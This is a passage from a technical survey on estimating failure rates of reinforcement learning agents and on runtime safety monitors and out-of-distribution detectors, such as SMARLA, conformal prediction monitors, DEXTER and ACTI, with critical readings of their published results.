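The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. The stale labels that *DreamTest* identified are a smaller problem here than in predicting single outcomes. Only the relative sizes of the predictions matter, so if further training divides every configuration's failure probability by the same factor, the proposal stays the same. If training instead removes the old failures and introduces new ones elsewhere, the predictor concentrates the tests in the wrong places. The weights still make the estimate correct on average, provided that no prediction is zero, but Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that with a limited number of episodes it will often be too low. They suggest running random tests alongside and using those results if several failures turn up, which at most doubles the amount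 of testing.

Later methods also learn where to sample. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a language model's weights so that it produces a rare event more often, then use the altered model as the proposal distribution. They tested this on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. This resembles using weaker agents, except that the evaluators create the failure-prone version on purpose. It also measures a different risk, because it estimates how often chance variation in the model's own outputs produces the event, whereas Uesato and colleagues varied the starting configuration.

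### Disturbances at every step

Danger often arises during an episode, for example when a sensor misreads a distance or another car brakes. To reweight such an episode, the tester multiplies the weights of all its steps. If each of 100 steps has a weight of 1.1, the episode's weight is about 13,800, and if each has a weight of 0.9, it is about 0.00003. A few episodes then dominate the estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reduces this problem by letting the proposal depend on the current state, so that it alters the disturbances where they matter. On four sequential systems, the method's estimates were more accurate than those from random testing and earlier importance sampling methods.

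Adaptive stress testing looks for the single most likely failure instead of estimating the total. In the version that Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe, a second reinforcement learning agent chooses the disturbances $x_t$, such as wind or the movements of other vehicles, while the system under test responds. It tries to solve

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to } s_T \text{ being a failure}$$

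At each step, the second agent's reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so more likely disturbances carry smaller penalties. At the end, the agent receives a bonus if the system failed, or a penalty that grows with the system's distance from failure. If one crash requires a single one-in-a-million disturbance and another requires five disturbances that each have a probability of one in ten, the method favors the five-disturbance crash because it is ten times more likely.

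Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, to find the most likely near mid-air collisions, and reported the results to its developers. They also ran a new system alongside an old one to find cases where only the new one fails, which is useful for checking an update.

The failure rate depends on the combined probability of all failures, not just the likeliest one. A million different paths to a crash, each with a probability of one in a billion, add up to one in a thousand. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that, in practice, the search for the likeliest failure also keeps finding the same types of failure, often ones that no driver could have avoided. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a wider range of failures.

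### Counting evidence from before the tests

The zero-failure bound doesn't use anything engineers knew before testing, but Bayesian inference can include that knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But when failures are rare, the test results barely constrain the estimate, and a prior chosen for convenience can largely determine it.

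Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for much less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering target $\epsilon$, and a floor below which it can't be. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the required bound $p$. After $n$ passes without a failure, this worst prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$ and the rest just above $p$, where a system that is too dangerous is hardest to expose. The assessor's confidence that the rate is at most $p$ is then

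$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Zhao and colleagues applied this to a self-driving car that must match the human rate of 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles and has a target rate 100 times lower. The zero-failure bound requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the target needs 69 million, and one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. For the agent that must fail in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes, also with a target 100 times lower, the formula gives 7,500 episodes at 90% prior confidence, 29,700 at 50% and 51,900 at 10%. The figure at 50% is almost the same as the zero-failure bound.

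One failure increases the required mileage much more than it does in the classical calculation. For a stricter bound of 4.12 fatal events per billion miles, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs about 186 million miles if there are no fatalities. After one fatality, Zhao and colleagues calculate 3.88 billion, about 21 times as many. Under the worst prior after a fatality, a car that meets the target is as safe as the floor allows, at one fatal event per $10^{15}$ miles. A fatality in such a car would be almost impossible, so the observed one is strong evidence that this car does not meet the target. If the floor were a thousand times higher, the assessor would still need about 2.2 billion miles.

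The savings depend on whether the assessor can justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. A neural-network policy on its own offers no comparable basis. No number of passes can support a bound lower than the target, $\epsilon$.

The most conservative prior for one question, such as confidence in a bound, may be optimistic for another, such as the expected failure rate. Test records can cause a similar problem when they include only the fact that a monitor failed, not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that even a conservative reading of such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

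### Adding up local estimates

An assessor can also build the failure rate up from small regions. Dong and colleagues do this for image classifiers and similar components by dividing the possible inputs into small cells:

$$\lambda=\sum_i Op_i\,(1-R_i)$$

$Op_i$, the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, is estimated from operational data. $R_i$, the probability that the classifier labels an input from that cell correctly, is estimated by testing small variations of known inputs. Studies of robustness often measure only whether the classifier's answer stays the same under such variations. That is not enough to estimate $R_i$, because a classifier that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly robust but usually wrong.

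The method assumes that successive inputs are independent and that each cell has only one correct label. Dong and colleagues support the second assumption with earlier measurements on image datasets, where images of different classes were far apart relative to the variations used in robustness studies.

This reasoning does not apply directly to a reinforcement learning agent, because nobody can supply the correct action for each region of states. A tester could instead treat the starting configuration as the input and a safety violation as the error. The sum would still be valid, but each local estimate would require many complete simulated episodes, because nearly identical starts can end differently.

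### The simulator, the profile and the frozen agent

All of these methods estimate the failure rate under test conditions, so the estimate leaves out any hazard that the simulator lacks, such as the pile-ups missing from the faster highway variant. Bensalem and colleagues ask developers to argue rigorously that the gap between simulated and real data is closed, and warn that a photorealistic image can still be unrealistic in ways that matter. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) predicts real performance from simulated runs, using importance weights to correct for how often each state occurs in reality, but these weights cannot correct for states that the simulator never produces.

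An error in the operational profile can matter just as much. Suppose an agent fails once in 100,000 drives in light traffic and once in 1,000 in heavy traffic. If heavy traffic makes up 1% of drives, the overall rate is about 2 in 100,000. If it makes up 10%, the rate is about 11 in 100,000, although the agent hasn't changed. In most experiments on simulated control tasks, researchers draw the starting configurations from a distribution they chose for convenience, so the failure rates they report apply to that distribution rather than to any real use.

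Test evidence applies only to the version of the agent that was tested, and further training does not reliably make an agent safer. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a Humanoid agent from successive stages of training, the failure rate rose and fell, and the last version was not the safest. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much testing an update requires after the old version of the car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed because the assessor has replaced a strong belief that the car meets its target with a weaker belief that it is no worse than its predecessor.

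## Predicting safety violations during operation

While an episode is running, a monitor has to predict whether it will fail, early enough for a fallback to act. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 doesn't identify which episode will fail. SMARLA, the monitor by Zolfagharian and colleagues, learns from past episodes how the agent's Q-values change before a violation. Other monitors predict the system's path over the next few steps and check it against a written safety rule.

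### From Q-values to an alarm

To build SMARLA, engineers run the agent from random starting states, record its Q-values at every step, and label each episode safe or unsafe. Zolfagharian and colleagues collected 2,200 episodes for Cart-Pole, of which 215 were unsafe, and 2,200 for Mountain Car, of which 279 were unsafe. For highway driving, they used 4,000 episodes with 222 crashes.

Like STARLA, SMARLA groups states with similar Q-values. It gives the Q-value of each action $a$ in a state $s$ a bucket number:

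$$b(s,a)=\lceil Q(s,a)/d \rceil$$

The brackets round up to a whole number, so $d$ is the bucket width. With $d=0.2$, a Q-value of 12.3 falls into bucket 62, which holds values above 12.2 and up to 12.4. Two states belong to the same abstract state if their bucket numbers match for every action, which means all five actions in highway driving. The boundaries are arbitrary, so 12.39 and 12.41 fall into different buckets even though they are closer together than 12.21 and 12.39, which share one.

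State abstraction reduced 115,730 highway states to 136 abstract ones. For Cart-Pole, a width of 0.11 reduced 424,962 states to 1,659, and for Mountain Car, a width of 5 reduced 247,035 to 13,171. If the width $d$ is too large, dangerous and harmless states merge, and if it is too small, each abstract state appears in too few episodes for a classifier to learn from it. The best width depends on the reward function, which sets the scale of the Q-values, so engineers have to search for it again for each agent.

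The monitor seems to work without accurate Q-values. In Mountain Car, bucket widths of up to 1,000 still gave near-best results. Total reward in that task never falls much below −400, so at that width accurate Q-values would all fall into one bucket and the monitor could not distinguish between episodes. The network's estimates were therefore probably far from the real rewards, but they still differed between safe and unsafe episodes.

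SMARLA then encodes each episode as a vector of ones and zeros, as STARLA does, and trains a random forest on these vectors to separate safe episodes from unsafe ones. In operation, the monitor updates the vector at every step and estimates the current probability of a violation by averaging the predictions of the forest's trees. This takes a few milliseconds.

The last step is to decide when the probability justifies an alarm. SMARLA calculates an interval around the average prediction $\bar X(t)$ at step $t$:

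$$\bar X(t)\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma(t)}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\sigma(t)$ is the standard deviation of the trees' predictions and $m$ is the number of trees. The engineer can set the alarm to sound when the upper bound, the average, or the lower bound reaches 50%. The upper bound reaches 50% first, so using it gives the earliest warnings but also the most false alarms.

### Results on three tasks

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the SMARLA monitor on another 1,000 random episodes for each task. They let every episode continue after an alarm to see whether a violation followed. SMARLA predicted all 99 violations in Cart-Pole, all 132 in Mountain Car, and 40 of 59 in highway driving.

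| Task | Alarm rule | False alarms | Average steps left before the violation | Fewest steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | Upper bound | 11 | 104.5 | 67 |
| Cart-Pole | Average | 2 | 96.5 | 46 |
| Cart-Pole | Lower bound | 0 | 83.4 | 8 |
| Mountain Car | Upper bound | 2 | 74.2 | 57 |
| Mountain Car | Average | 1 | 62.7 | 32 |
| Mountain Car | Lower bound | 1 | 50.8 | 19 |
| Highway | Upper bound | 46 | 3.1 | 1 |
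| Highway | Average | 40 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Highway | Lower bound | 38 | 3.0 | 1 |

The Cart-Pole and Mountain Car results are strong, but by the zero-failure formula, 99 out of 99 and 132 out of 132 are still consistent with miss rates of up to 3.0% and 2.2%. The results may also be slightly optimistic, because Zolfagharian and colleagues compared thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75% on the same test episodes before choosing 50%.

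In both tasks, danger builds up over many steps. In one unsafe Mountain Car episode, the predicted probability of a violation rose while the car was on the right-hand slope, gathering speed towards the left border, and by the end the car was moving too fast to stop. This gradual build-up makes violations easier to predict early, but a prediction is useful only if something can still prevent the violation. The experiments did not test whether an alarm would come early enough to prevent one, since nothing intervened after an alarm.

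Highway driving is much closer to a practical application, but the headline figures make the results there look much better than they are. Zolfagharian and colleagues report a recall of 96.6% after step 10. This is a weighted average of the recall for safe drives and the recall for unsafe ones, which equals the share of all drives that the monitor classified correctly. Only 59 of the 1,000 drives ended in a crash, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 94.1%. The monitor predicted 40 of the 59 crashes, so its recall in the usual sense was 68%. With so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 78%. The paper's F1-score, which combines precision and recall and is averaged equally over the two classes, gives a better idea of the problem. It was 82% after step 10.

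The claim that SMARLA predicts violations about halfway through an episode should also be read with care. For highway driving, Zolfagharian and colleagues state that at step 15, 48% of the steps remain before the agent reaches an unsafe state. That figure is $(29-15)/29$, where 29 is the average length of all drives, most of which were safe. Drives that crashed were much shorter. Under the upper-bound rule, the average alarm came at step 4 with 3 steps left, so the average predicted crash came at about step 7. Many of the crashes had therefore already happened by step 15, when the monitor reached its reported accuracy. The table's lead times are a better measure of how early the monitor warns. A full drive lasts 30 steps and the simulator's time limit is 30 seconds, so each step probably lasts one second. At 30 metres per second, the shortest warning would come 30 metres before the crash.

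The number of false alarms depends on how one counts them. By step 15, the monitor classified 97% of the 1,000 highway drives correctly and misclassified 30. Of those errors, 19 were missed crashes, which leaves about 11 false alarms, far fewer than the 40 or more in the table. The table probably counts every safe drive in which an alarm sounded at any time, while the accuracy at step 15 leaves out alarms that had stopped by then. The larger count matters because the first alarm triggers the fallback. If the upper-bound rule caught 40 crashes and raised 46 false alarms, more than half of its alarms were false. It may have caught a few more than 40, since an alarm could have sounded and stopped before a crash.

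The lead times in the table are unreliable for choosing between rules, because the averages must cover different crashes. On the highway, the lower-bound rule has the earliest average warning, at step 3.6, compared with 4.0 for the upper-bound rule. But in any single drive, the lower bound can't pass 50% before the upper bound does. The lower-bound rule probably missed some of the crashes that developed late, which brought its average down.

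Zolfagharian and colleagues suspected that the highway vectors contained too little information, so they replaced the ones and zeros with counts of how often the agent had visited each abstract state. By step 20, the F1-score reached 91.9%, compared with about 85% for the binary vectors. But false alarms under the upper-bound rule rose from 46 to 67, and the improvement came long after the average crash.

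The counts also revealed a problem with training the forest on complete episodes when it has to make predictions from incomplete ones. With buckets 0.9 or wider, the count-based monitor began each drive with a violation probability above the alarm threshold and lowered it as the drive went on. This is probably because the counts add up to the number of steps so far. In the training data, a low total meant that the car had crashed early, but in operation every drive starts with a low total. Zolfagharian and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing narrower buckets, but they still trained the forest only on complete episodes.

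### What the interval and the Q-values leave out

SMARLA's interval measures only how precisely the forest's trees determine their own average. Zolfagharian and colleagues interpret it as a measure of how sure the monitor is, saying that the actual violation probability has a 97.5% chance of being below the upper bound. But the bound depends on the number of trees. If 46% of 100 trees predict a violation, the upper bound is 56% and the alarm sounds. If 46% of 1,000 trees do, the bound is 49% and the alarm does not sound, even though the training data and the agent's state are the same. Adding more trees could shrink the interval to almost nothing without providing any more information about the agent.

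In practice, the upper-bound rule works as a lower threshold. If each tree votes yes or no, the alarm sounds once about 40% of 100 trees, or about 47% of 1,000 trees, predict a violation. An engineer who wants earlier alarms could set the threshold to 40% directly and check how many false alarms result.

Disagreement within a group of models can also be a poor sign of danger in general. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. For comparison, its developers trained five copies of the same policy from different random seeds and treated disagreement between their actions as a warning. On 480 episodes of the Candy Pick task, this method scored 0.525, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the policy failed under familiar conditions, the copies tended to choose the same wrong action. SMARLA's trees are classifiers rather than copies of the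 agent, but they all learn from the same labelled episodes, so they can all miss a danger that is absent from those episodes.

Such a danger may not change the vector, because SMARLA ignores any abstract state that never appeared in training. The probability then stays the same too. Zolfagharian and colleagues discuss stopping the agent whenever it enters a new state, but they chose to ignore new states because their test episodes contained only a few and the monitor could still classify those episodes correctly. That choice is reasonable for test episodes that come from the same simulator and the same random starts as the training episodes, but the test results are weak evidence about operation in new conditions.

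Because Q-values estimate only reward, SMARLA also depends on violations lowering the reward, as they do in all three tasks. Leaving the track ends a Cart-Pole episode and a crash ends a drive, so the agent receives no further reward. Crossing the left border in Mountain Car subtracts 200 points. If the reward function omits a requirement, such as a safe following distance, violations of it might barely affect the Q-values, leaving the monitor little to learn from.

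As with STARLA, a well-trained agent produces few violations to learn from. One that fails in 56 of 100,000 random starts would produce about two unsafe episodes in 4,000. Zolfagharian and colleagues propose the same remedy, adding episodes from the late stages of training. A guided search could also supply more failures, but the forest might then learn to recognise the failures the search tends to find rather than the common ones.

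Finally, SMARLA needs a Q-value for every available action, so it works only with agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. Zolfagharian and colleagues note that engineers can convert a continuous action, such as a steering angle, into a set of discrete ones, but they did not test this. They also did not compare SMARLA with any other monitor, so their results can't show whether a simple rule, such as an alarm when the car is closing quickly on the one ahead, would have caught as many crashes.

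### Checking a predicted path against a written rule

Where engineers can write the safety requirement as a formula, a monitor doesn't need Q-values or examples of violations. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, describe a monitor that predicts the system's next five states from its last five and checks whether they break the rule. They write the rule in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements that involve time, such as "always stay clear of obstacles for the next five steps". For a vehicle that must stay more than a distance $c$ from every obstacle, the safety margin over the next $H$ steps is

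$$\rho=\min_{\text{steps}}\ \min_{\text{obstacles}}\ (\text{distance}-c)$$

A positive $\rho$ means the vehicle satisfies the rule. If $c$ is 0.3 metres and the predicted path comes within 0.42 metres of a wall, the predicted margin $\hat\rho$ is 0.12 metres.

The predicted margin can be wrong, so the monitor needs an allowance for error. Conformal prediction calculates this allowance from past errors. The engineer sets aside calibration cases not used in training and measures how far the model overestimated the margin in each, $\hat\rho-\rho$. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the allowance $C$ is the 90th smallest of these errors. If a new case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than $C$. The alarm sounds when $\hat\rho<C$. If $C$ is 0.15 metres, a predicted margin of 0.12 metres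 sets it off.

Conformal prediction works with any prediction model, but a bad model leads to a large allowance for error and many false alarms. It requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case could swap places without changing the probabilities. Successive moments of one drive break this condition because they depend on each other. A change in the environment also breaks it.

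Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts to such changes. After each step, it updates the error rate $\delta_t$ that it uses to set the next allowance:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\gamma(\delta-e_t)$$

Here $\delta$ is the target error rate, $e_t$ is 1 if the latest known error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets how fast $\delta_t$ adjusts. Lin, Dutta and colleagues used $\delta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.005$. An excessive error lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.0045, which makes the next allowance larger, and an acceptable one raises it by 0.0005. In the long run, the share of excessive errors settles at 10%, whatever happens in the environment.

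The monitor also saves the paths it predicted badly, and the engineers group similar ones and train an additional prediction model for each group. In operation, the monitor selects the model that best fits the recent path. The engineers keep the old models because one that had learned to predict the corners of a course became worse on its straight sections.

The experiments used two simulated vehicles whose agents output continuous steering commands. A model racing car drove around a square corridor 1.5 metres wide, using 21 laser distance readings to steer. Lin, Dutta and colleagues changed its conditions by removing up to five of the readings or adding random noise. A larger car drove on a two-lane track. Its agent had trained with one other vehicle and then faced up to five. Each table cell gives recall and then precision, in percent.

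| Conditions | Prediction alone | Conformal | Adaptive | Adaptive with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, as in training | 40 / 93 | 66 / 68 | 90 / 56 | – |
| Corridor, five readings missing | 48 / 100 | 56 / 85 | 56 / 92 | 94 / 76 |
| Corridor, strongest noise | 79 / 97 | 90 / 79 | 96 / 61 | 98 / 79 |
| Track, up to five other vehicles | 82 / 71 | 90 / 67 | 97 / 54 | 98 / 59 |

With retraining, the monitor caught at least 94% of violations in these changed conditions and gave warnings nearly five steps ahead on average, close to its five-step limit. On the crowded track, about four in ten alarms were still false. When five readings were missing, the adaptive method alone did no better than ordinary conformal prediction, and nearly all of the improvement came from retraining. The monitor can retrain only after it has collected enough bad predictions, so the first drives in new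 conditions still rely on the old model.

Ordinary conformal prediction often missed its 90% target. The true margin was within the allowance in 92% of cases in the familiar corridor, but in only 72% under the strongest noise and 64% on the most crowded track. Even on the track with one other vehicle, as in training, it was within the allowance in only 83% of cases. An earlier method, robust conformal prediction, tolerates a limited change in conditions, but it reached only 36% to 52%. This is odd, because such a method should set a wider allowance than the ordinary version, and it makes the comparison hard to interpret.

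A monitor could reach the 90% target and still catch fewer than 90% of violations, because the target applies to all steps together and most steps are safe. If a violation is near in only 5% of steps, the monitor could be wrong about all of those and still be right 95% of the time. In the familiar corridor, ordinary conformal prediction was within its allowance 92% of the time but caught only 66% of violations.

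The adaptive guarantee also needs time to take effect. With the settings used in these experiments, it ensures that the allowance will be large enough in at least $90\%-2100\%/T$ of cases on average over $T$ steps, which is 79.5% over 200 steps and only 20% over 30 steps. The method also adjusts only after an error, and the first serious error may be a crash. Even in the long run, if the monitor never raises an alarm, the theory supports only the conclusion that the vehicle satisfies its rule at least 90% of the time, which is far less reliable than one failure in 10,000 episodes.

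The monitor also had better data than the agent. Lin, Dutta and colleagues assume that it receives the vehicle's state and the positions of all obstacles without error. They removed or distorted the laser readings only for the agent. On a real vehicle, the monitor might depend on the same faulty sensor, and neither the prediction nor the written rule would help if an obstacle were missing from the monitor's data.

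In return, the method does not need the agent's Q-values, works with continuous actions, and can learn from safe driving as well as from violations. It also distinguishes danger from unfamiliarity. In a preliminary Cart-Pole experiment, Lin, Dutta and colleagues changed the gravity and the length and mass of the pole. Often, the resulting movements were very unlike those in training but the agent still kept the pole up. Changing the mass made little difference to its average performance. A monitor that raised an alarm at anything unfamiliar would have stopped many safe runs. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2025), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, also predict a measure of safety over time, for systems whose internal workings and training data engineers may not have access to.

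### Robots that choose continuous movements

Recent research on monitors for continuous actions has focused on robots. Many robot policies generate a short sequence of movements at a time, and they often learn by imitating people rather than from rewards. The evidence therefore applies only partly to reinforcement learning agents, although in both cases the monitor must recognise a failure before it happens.

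*ActProbe* (2026) needs the least information of these monitors because it uses only the agent's actions. It feeds them to a small neural network that outputs a probability of failure at each step. In tests on several policies and benchmarks, it raised alarms before a failure became visible. On tasks it had not trained on, its early predictions were better than those of competing monitors, which used the policy's internal signals or other data. It also predicted failures of a real robot on new picking tasks. Actions are hard to hide even when a supplier refuses to expose Q-values, so ActProbe avoids one of SMARLA's main limits.

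*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines one signal for how unusual the robot's observations are with another for how uncertain its generated actions are. Conformal prediction sets the threshold for each. The monitor raises an alarm only when both signals exceed their thresholds, and it still predicted 91% of failures. Raising an alarm when either signal exceeds its threshold gives earlier warnings and catches more failures, but also produces more false alarms. The paper recommends this version where a failure could injure someone. SMARLA offers a similar choice between its upper and lower bounds, but those bounds come from the same set of trees, while the two signals here measure different things about the robot.

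Both of these monitors react to what the policy has already observed or generated. The monitor in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts the consequences of a proposed action before the robot carries it out. One part recognises from camera images that a failure is developing, and another predicts the situation after the action and estimates its risk. The paper reports a good balance between accuracy and early warning in simulation and on real robots. If an agent is about to accelerate towards a slower car, this check could come one decision earlier than a check on the current state.

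How developers label the training data also affects how early a monitor can warn. SMARLA gives a whole episode one label, so its forest does not learn which steps were dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) labels every step with a value that shrinks the further the step is from the unsafe event. The paper compares its predictor with an earlier one, SafeFall, whose safety score tends to stay high and then drop sharply just before the failure. Such a score can look accurate when predictions are only counted as correct or incorrect, yet leave almost no time to act.

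Some monitors detect failures as they occur instead of predicting them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents one called Sentinel, which detects, for example, when a robot stalls or drifts away from its task. This is soon enough if someone can restart a robot that has stopped in front of a shelf, but a monitor for a car closing on a slower one at 30 metres per second has to raise the alarm before the failure begins.

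## Detecting situations the agent was not trained for

SMARLA and other monitors that learn from past episodes may give no warning in conditions absent from those episodes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can catch some of these conditions by raising an alarm when the agent's situation is unlike those in training, whether or not a violation seems likely. Engineers can fit the detector to normal episodes alone.

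An agent with continuous sensor readings almost never encounters the same state twice, so strictly speaking, nearly every situation is new. The detector therefore needs a measure of how far a situation differs from those seen in training, and that measure determines which changes it can find.

### What can change

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sensory from semantic anomalies. A sensory anomaly, such as dirt on part of a camera lens, changes what the agent observes but not how the world behaves. A semantic anomaly, such as ice that lengthens a car's braking distance, changes how the world responds to the agent's actions. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) had already tested both kinds by altering the physics of simple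 control tasks and corrupting the images in visual ones.

Some disturbances show up only over a sequence of steps. Suppose a distance sensor is normally wrong by up to half a metre, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If a fault makes it read half a metre too high for twenty steps in a row, each reading is as plausible as before, but the errors no longer cancel out. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that earlier tests neglected such cases, because they added independent noise at every step or changed a constant such as gravity. In their own tests, the noise $Y_t$ depends on its past:

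$$Y_t=\phi\,Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is new random noise and $\phi$ sets how much of the previous value carries over. The agent trains with independent noise. At a random point in each test episode, the noise becomes correlated over time but no larger. In a second version, $Y_t$ depends on $Y_{t-2}$ instead of $Y_{t-1}$, so neighbouring values stay uncorrelated. The noise either distorts the agent's observations or alters the state before each transition, which changes the dynamics.

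### How the detectors measure unfamiliarity

One family of detectors learns how the world normally responds. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced PEDM, which later studies use as a standard of comparison. It trains several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, draws a number of predictions $\hat s^{(k)}_{t+1}$ from them, and scores the step by its distance from the closest one:

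$$\text{score}_t=\min_k\,\lVert \hat s^{(k)}_{t+1}-s_{t+1}\rVert$$

If the networks predict that braking will slow a car from 30 to between 26 and 28 metres per second, but the car slows only to 29.5, the score is high.

Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) proposed detecting unfamiliar situations from the agent's own uncertainty, since uncertainty that comes from a lack of data should be lower in situations the agent met during training. Engineers can estimate this uncertainty from the disagreement within an ensemble of separately trained networks, without comparing predictions with what happens next. However, the networks can agree and be wrong, like the copied robot policies in *TAIL-Safe*. If the brakes fail in a state that looks ordinary, every network predicts normal braking and the disagreement stays low.

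Time-series detectors look at several steps together. DEXTER, the detector that Nasvytis and colleagues built for correlated noise, takes the last ten values of each state variable and calculates hundreds of statistics from them, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It passes these to an isolation forest, a set of trees that split the data at random points. Unusual data end up alone after few splits, which gives them a high anomaly score. A variant, DEXTER+C, accumulates the scores $A_t$ over an episode:

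$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+A_t-\bar A)$$

$\bar A$ is the average score in normal operation, so a long run of slightly raised scores can set off the alarm even if no single score would. Nasvytis and colleagues set the threshold to give a false alarm in 1% of normal episodes.

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, keep DEXTER's isolation forests but replace its 794 statistics per variable with two. One is the average of the ten values. The other measures how close the latest value $x_w$ is to the rest of the window:

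$$k=s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\sum_{i}(x_w-x_i)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The constants $s$ and $\sigma$ set its scale and sensitivity.

### Results on correlated noise

These studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen abnormal step higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector reaches 1. The table averages the published AUROC values over noise levels or types of change. Reacher is a simulated two-jointed arm that reaches for a target.

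| Test | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole, correlated sensor noise | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Reacher, sensor noise correlated with previous step | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Reacher, sensor noise correlated with two steps before | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Cart-Pole, correlated noise in the dynamics | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Reacher, correlated noise in the dynamics | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
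| Reacher, minor changes to actions, forces or mass | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Reacher, severe changes to actions, forces or mass | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

PEDM was close to chance on most of the correlated noise because it scores each transition separately. For example, in the two Reacher rows for sensor noise, it did well when neighbouring values were correlated but no better than chance when the correlation skipped a step.

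The ranking reverses for severe changes that are visible in a single step. In Cart-Pole, the accumulating version of PEDM detected severe changes within three steps on average, while DEXTER+C took at least 50, probably because its ten-step window still contains normal data at first. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest running both kinds of detector together.

The main claims for DEEDEE are that it uses about 600 times less computation and improves accuracy by about 5 points on average. The first claim is consistent with the training times on a task in which an arm pushes an object, where DEEDEE took 2 seconds and DEXTER took 20 minutes. PEDM took 4 minutes, about 110 times as long as DEEDEE. The 5 points are AUROC points on the correlated sensor noise, where DEXTER scored 0.81 and DEEDEE 0.86, and do not mean that 5% more alarms were correct. With noise in the dynamics, the gain was 9 points.

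On the older tests of changed actions, forces or mass, DEEDEE scored about 3 points lower than DEXTER. Part of that gap may come from a copying error. For changed body mass in Reacher, Nasvytis and colleagues reported DEXTER scores of 0.71 and 0.73, but Aljaafari and colleagues list them as 0.85 and 0.88, the same figures as for the pushing task. With the original figures, the gap is about half as large.

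Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why two statistics that ignore the order of earlier values can detect correlation over time. The likely reason is that correlated errors cancel out much less than independent ones when averaged over ten steps. With $\phi=0.95$, the average of ten noise values typically strays 2.9 times as far from zero as the average of ten independent values of the same size. If this explanation is right, DEEDEE could miss correlated disturbances that leave the window's average and spread unchanged.

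### Running transitions backwards

A large prediction error can mean that something is wrong, or only that the step was hard to predict, such as the moment a walking robot's foot hits the ground. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate the two with an idea from physics. Their detector, ACTI, trains one model to predict the next state and another to recover the previous state from the next one. It then compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same transition:

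$$i_t=\log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t)$$

When a step is hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should largely cancel out, leaving a clearer signal of abnormal behaviour. ACTI measures how far $i_t$ is from its normal value at that point in an episode and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

The experiments covered six simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft, running as a four-legged "ant", and playing a simplified version of the video game *Breakout*. Each task had ten separately trained agents. The main comparison used four faults: random sensor noise, sensor readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in all readings, and an actuator that sticks. The table shows five of the fifteen detectors.

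| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate when catching 95% of abnormal steps | Average delay, steps | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 13% | 11 | 1.7 µs |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22% | 13 | 222 µs |
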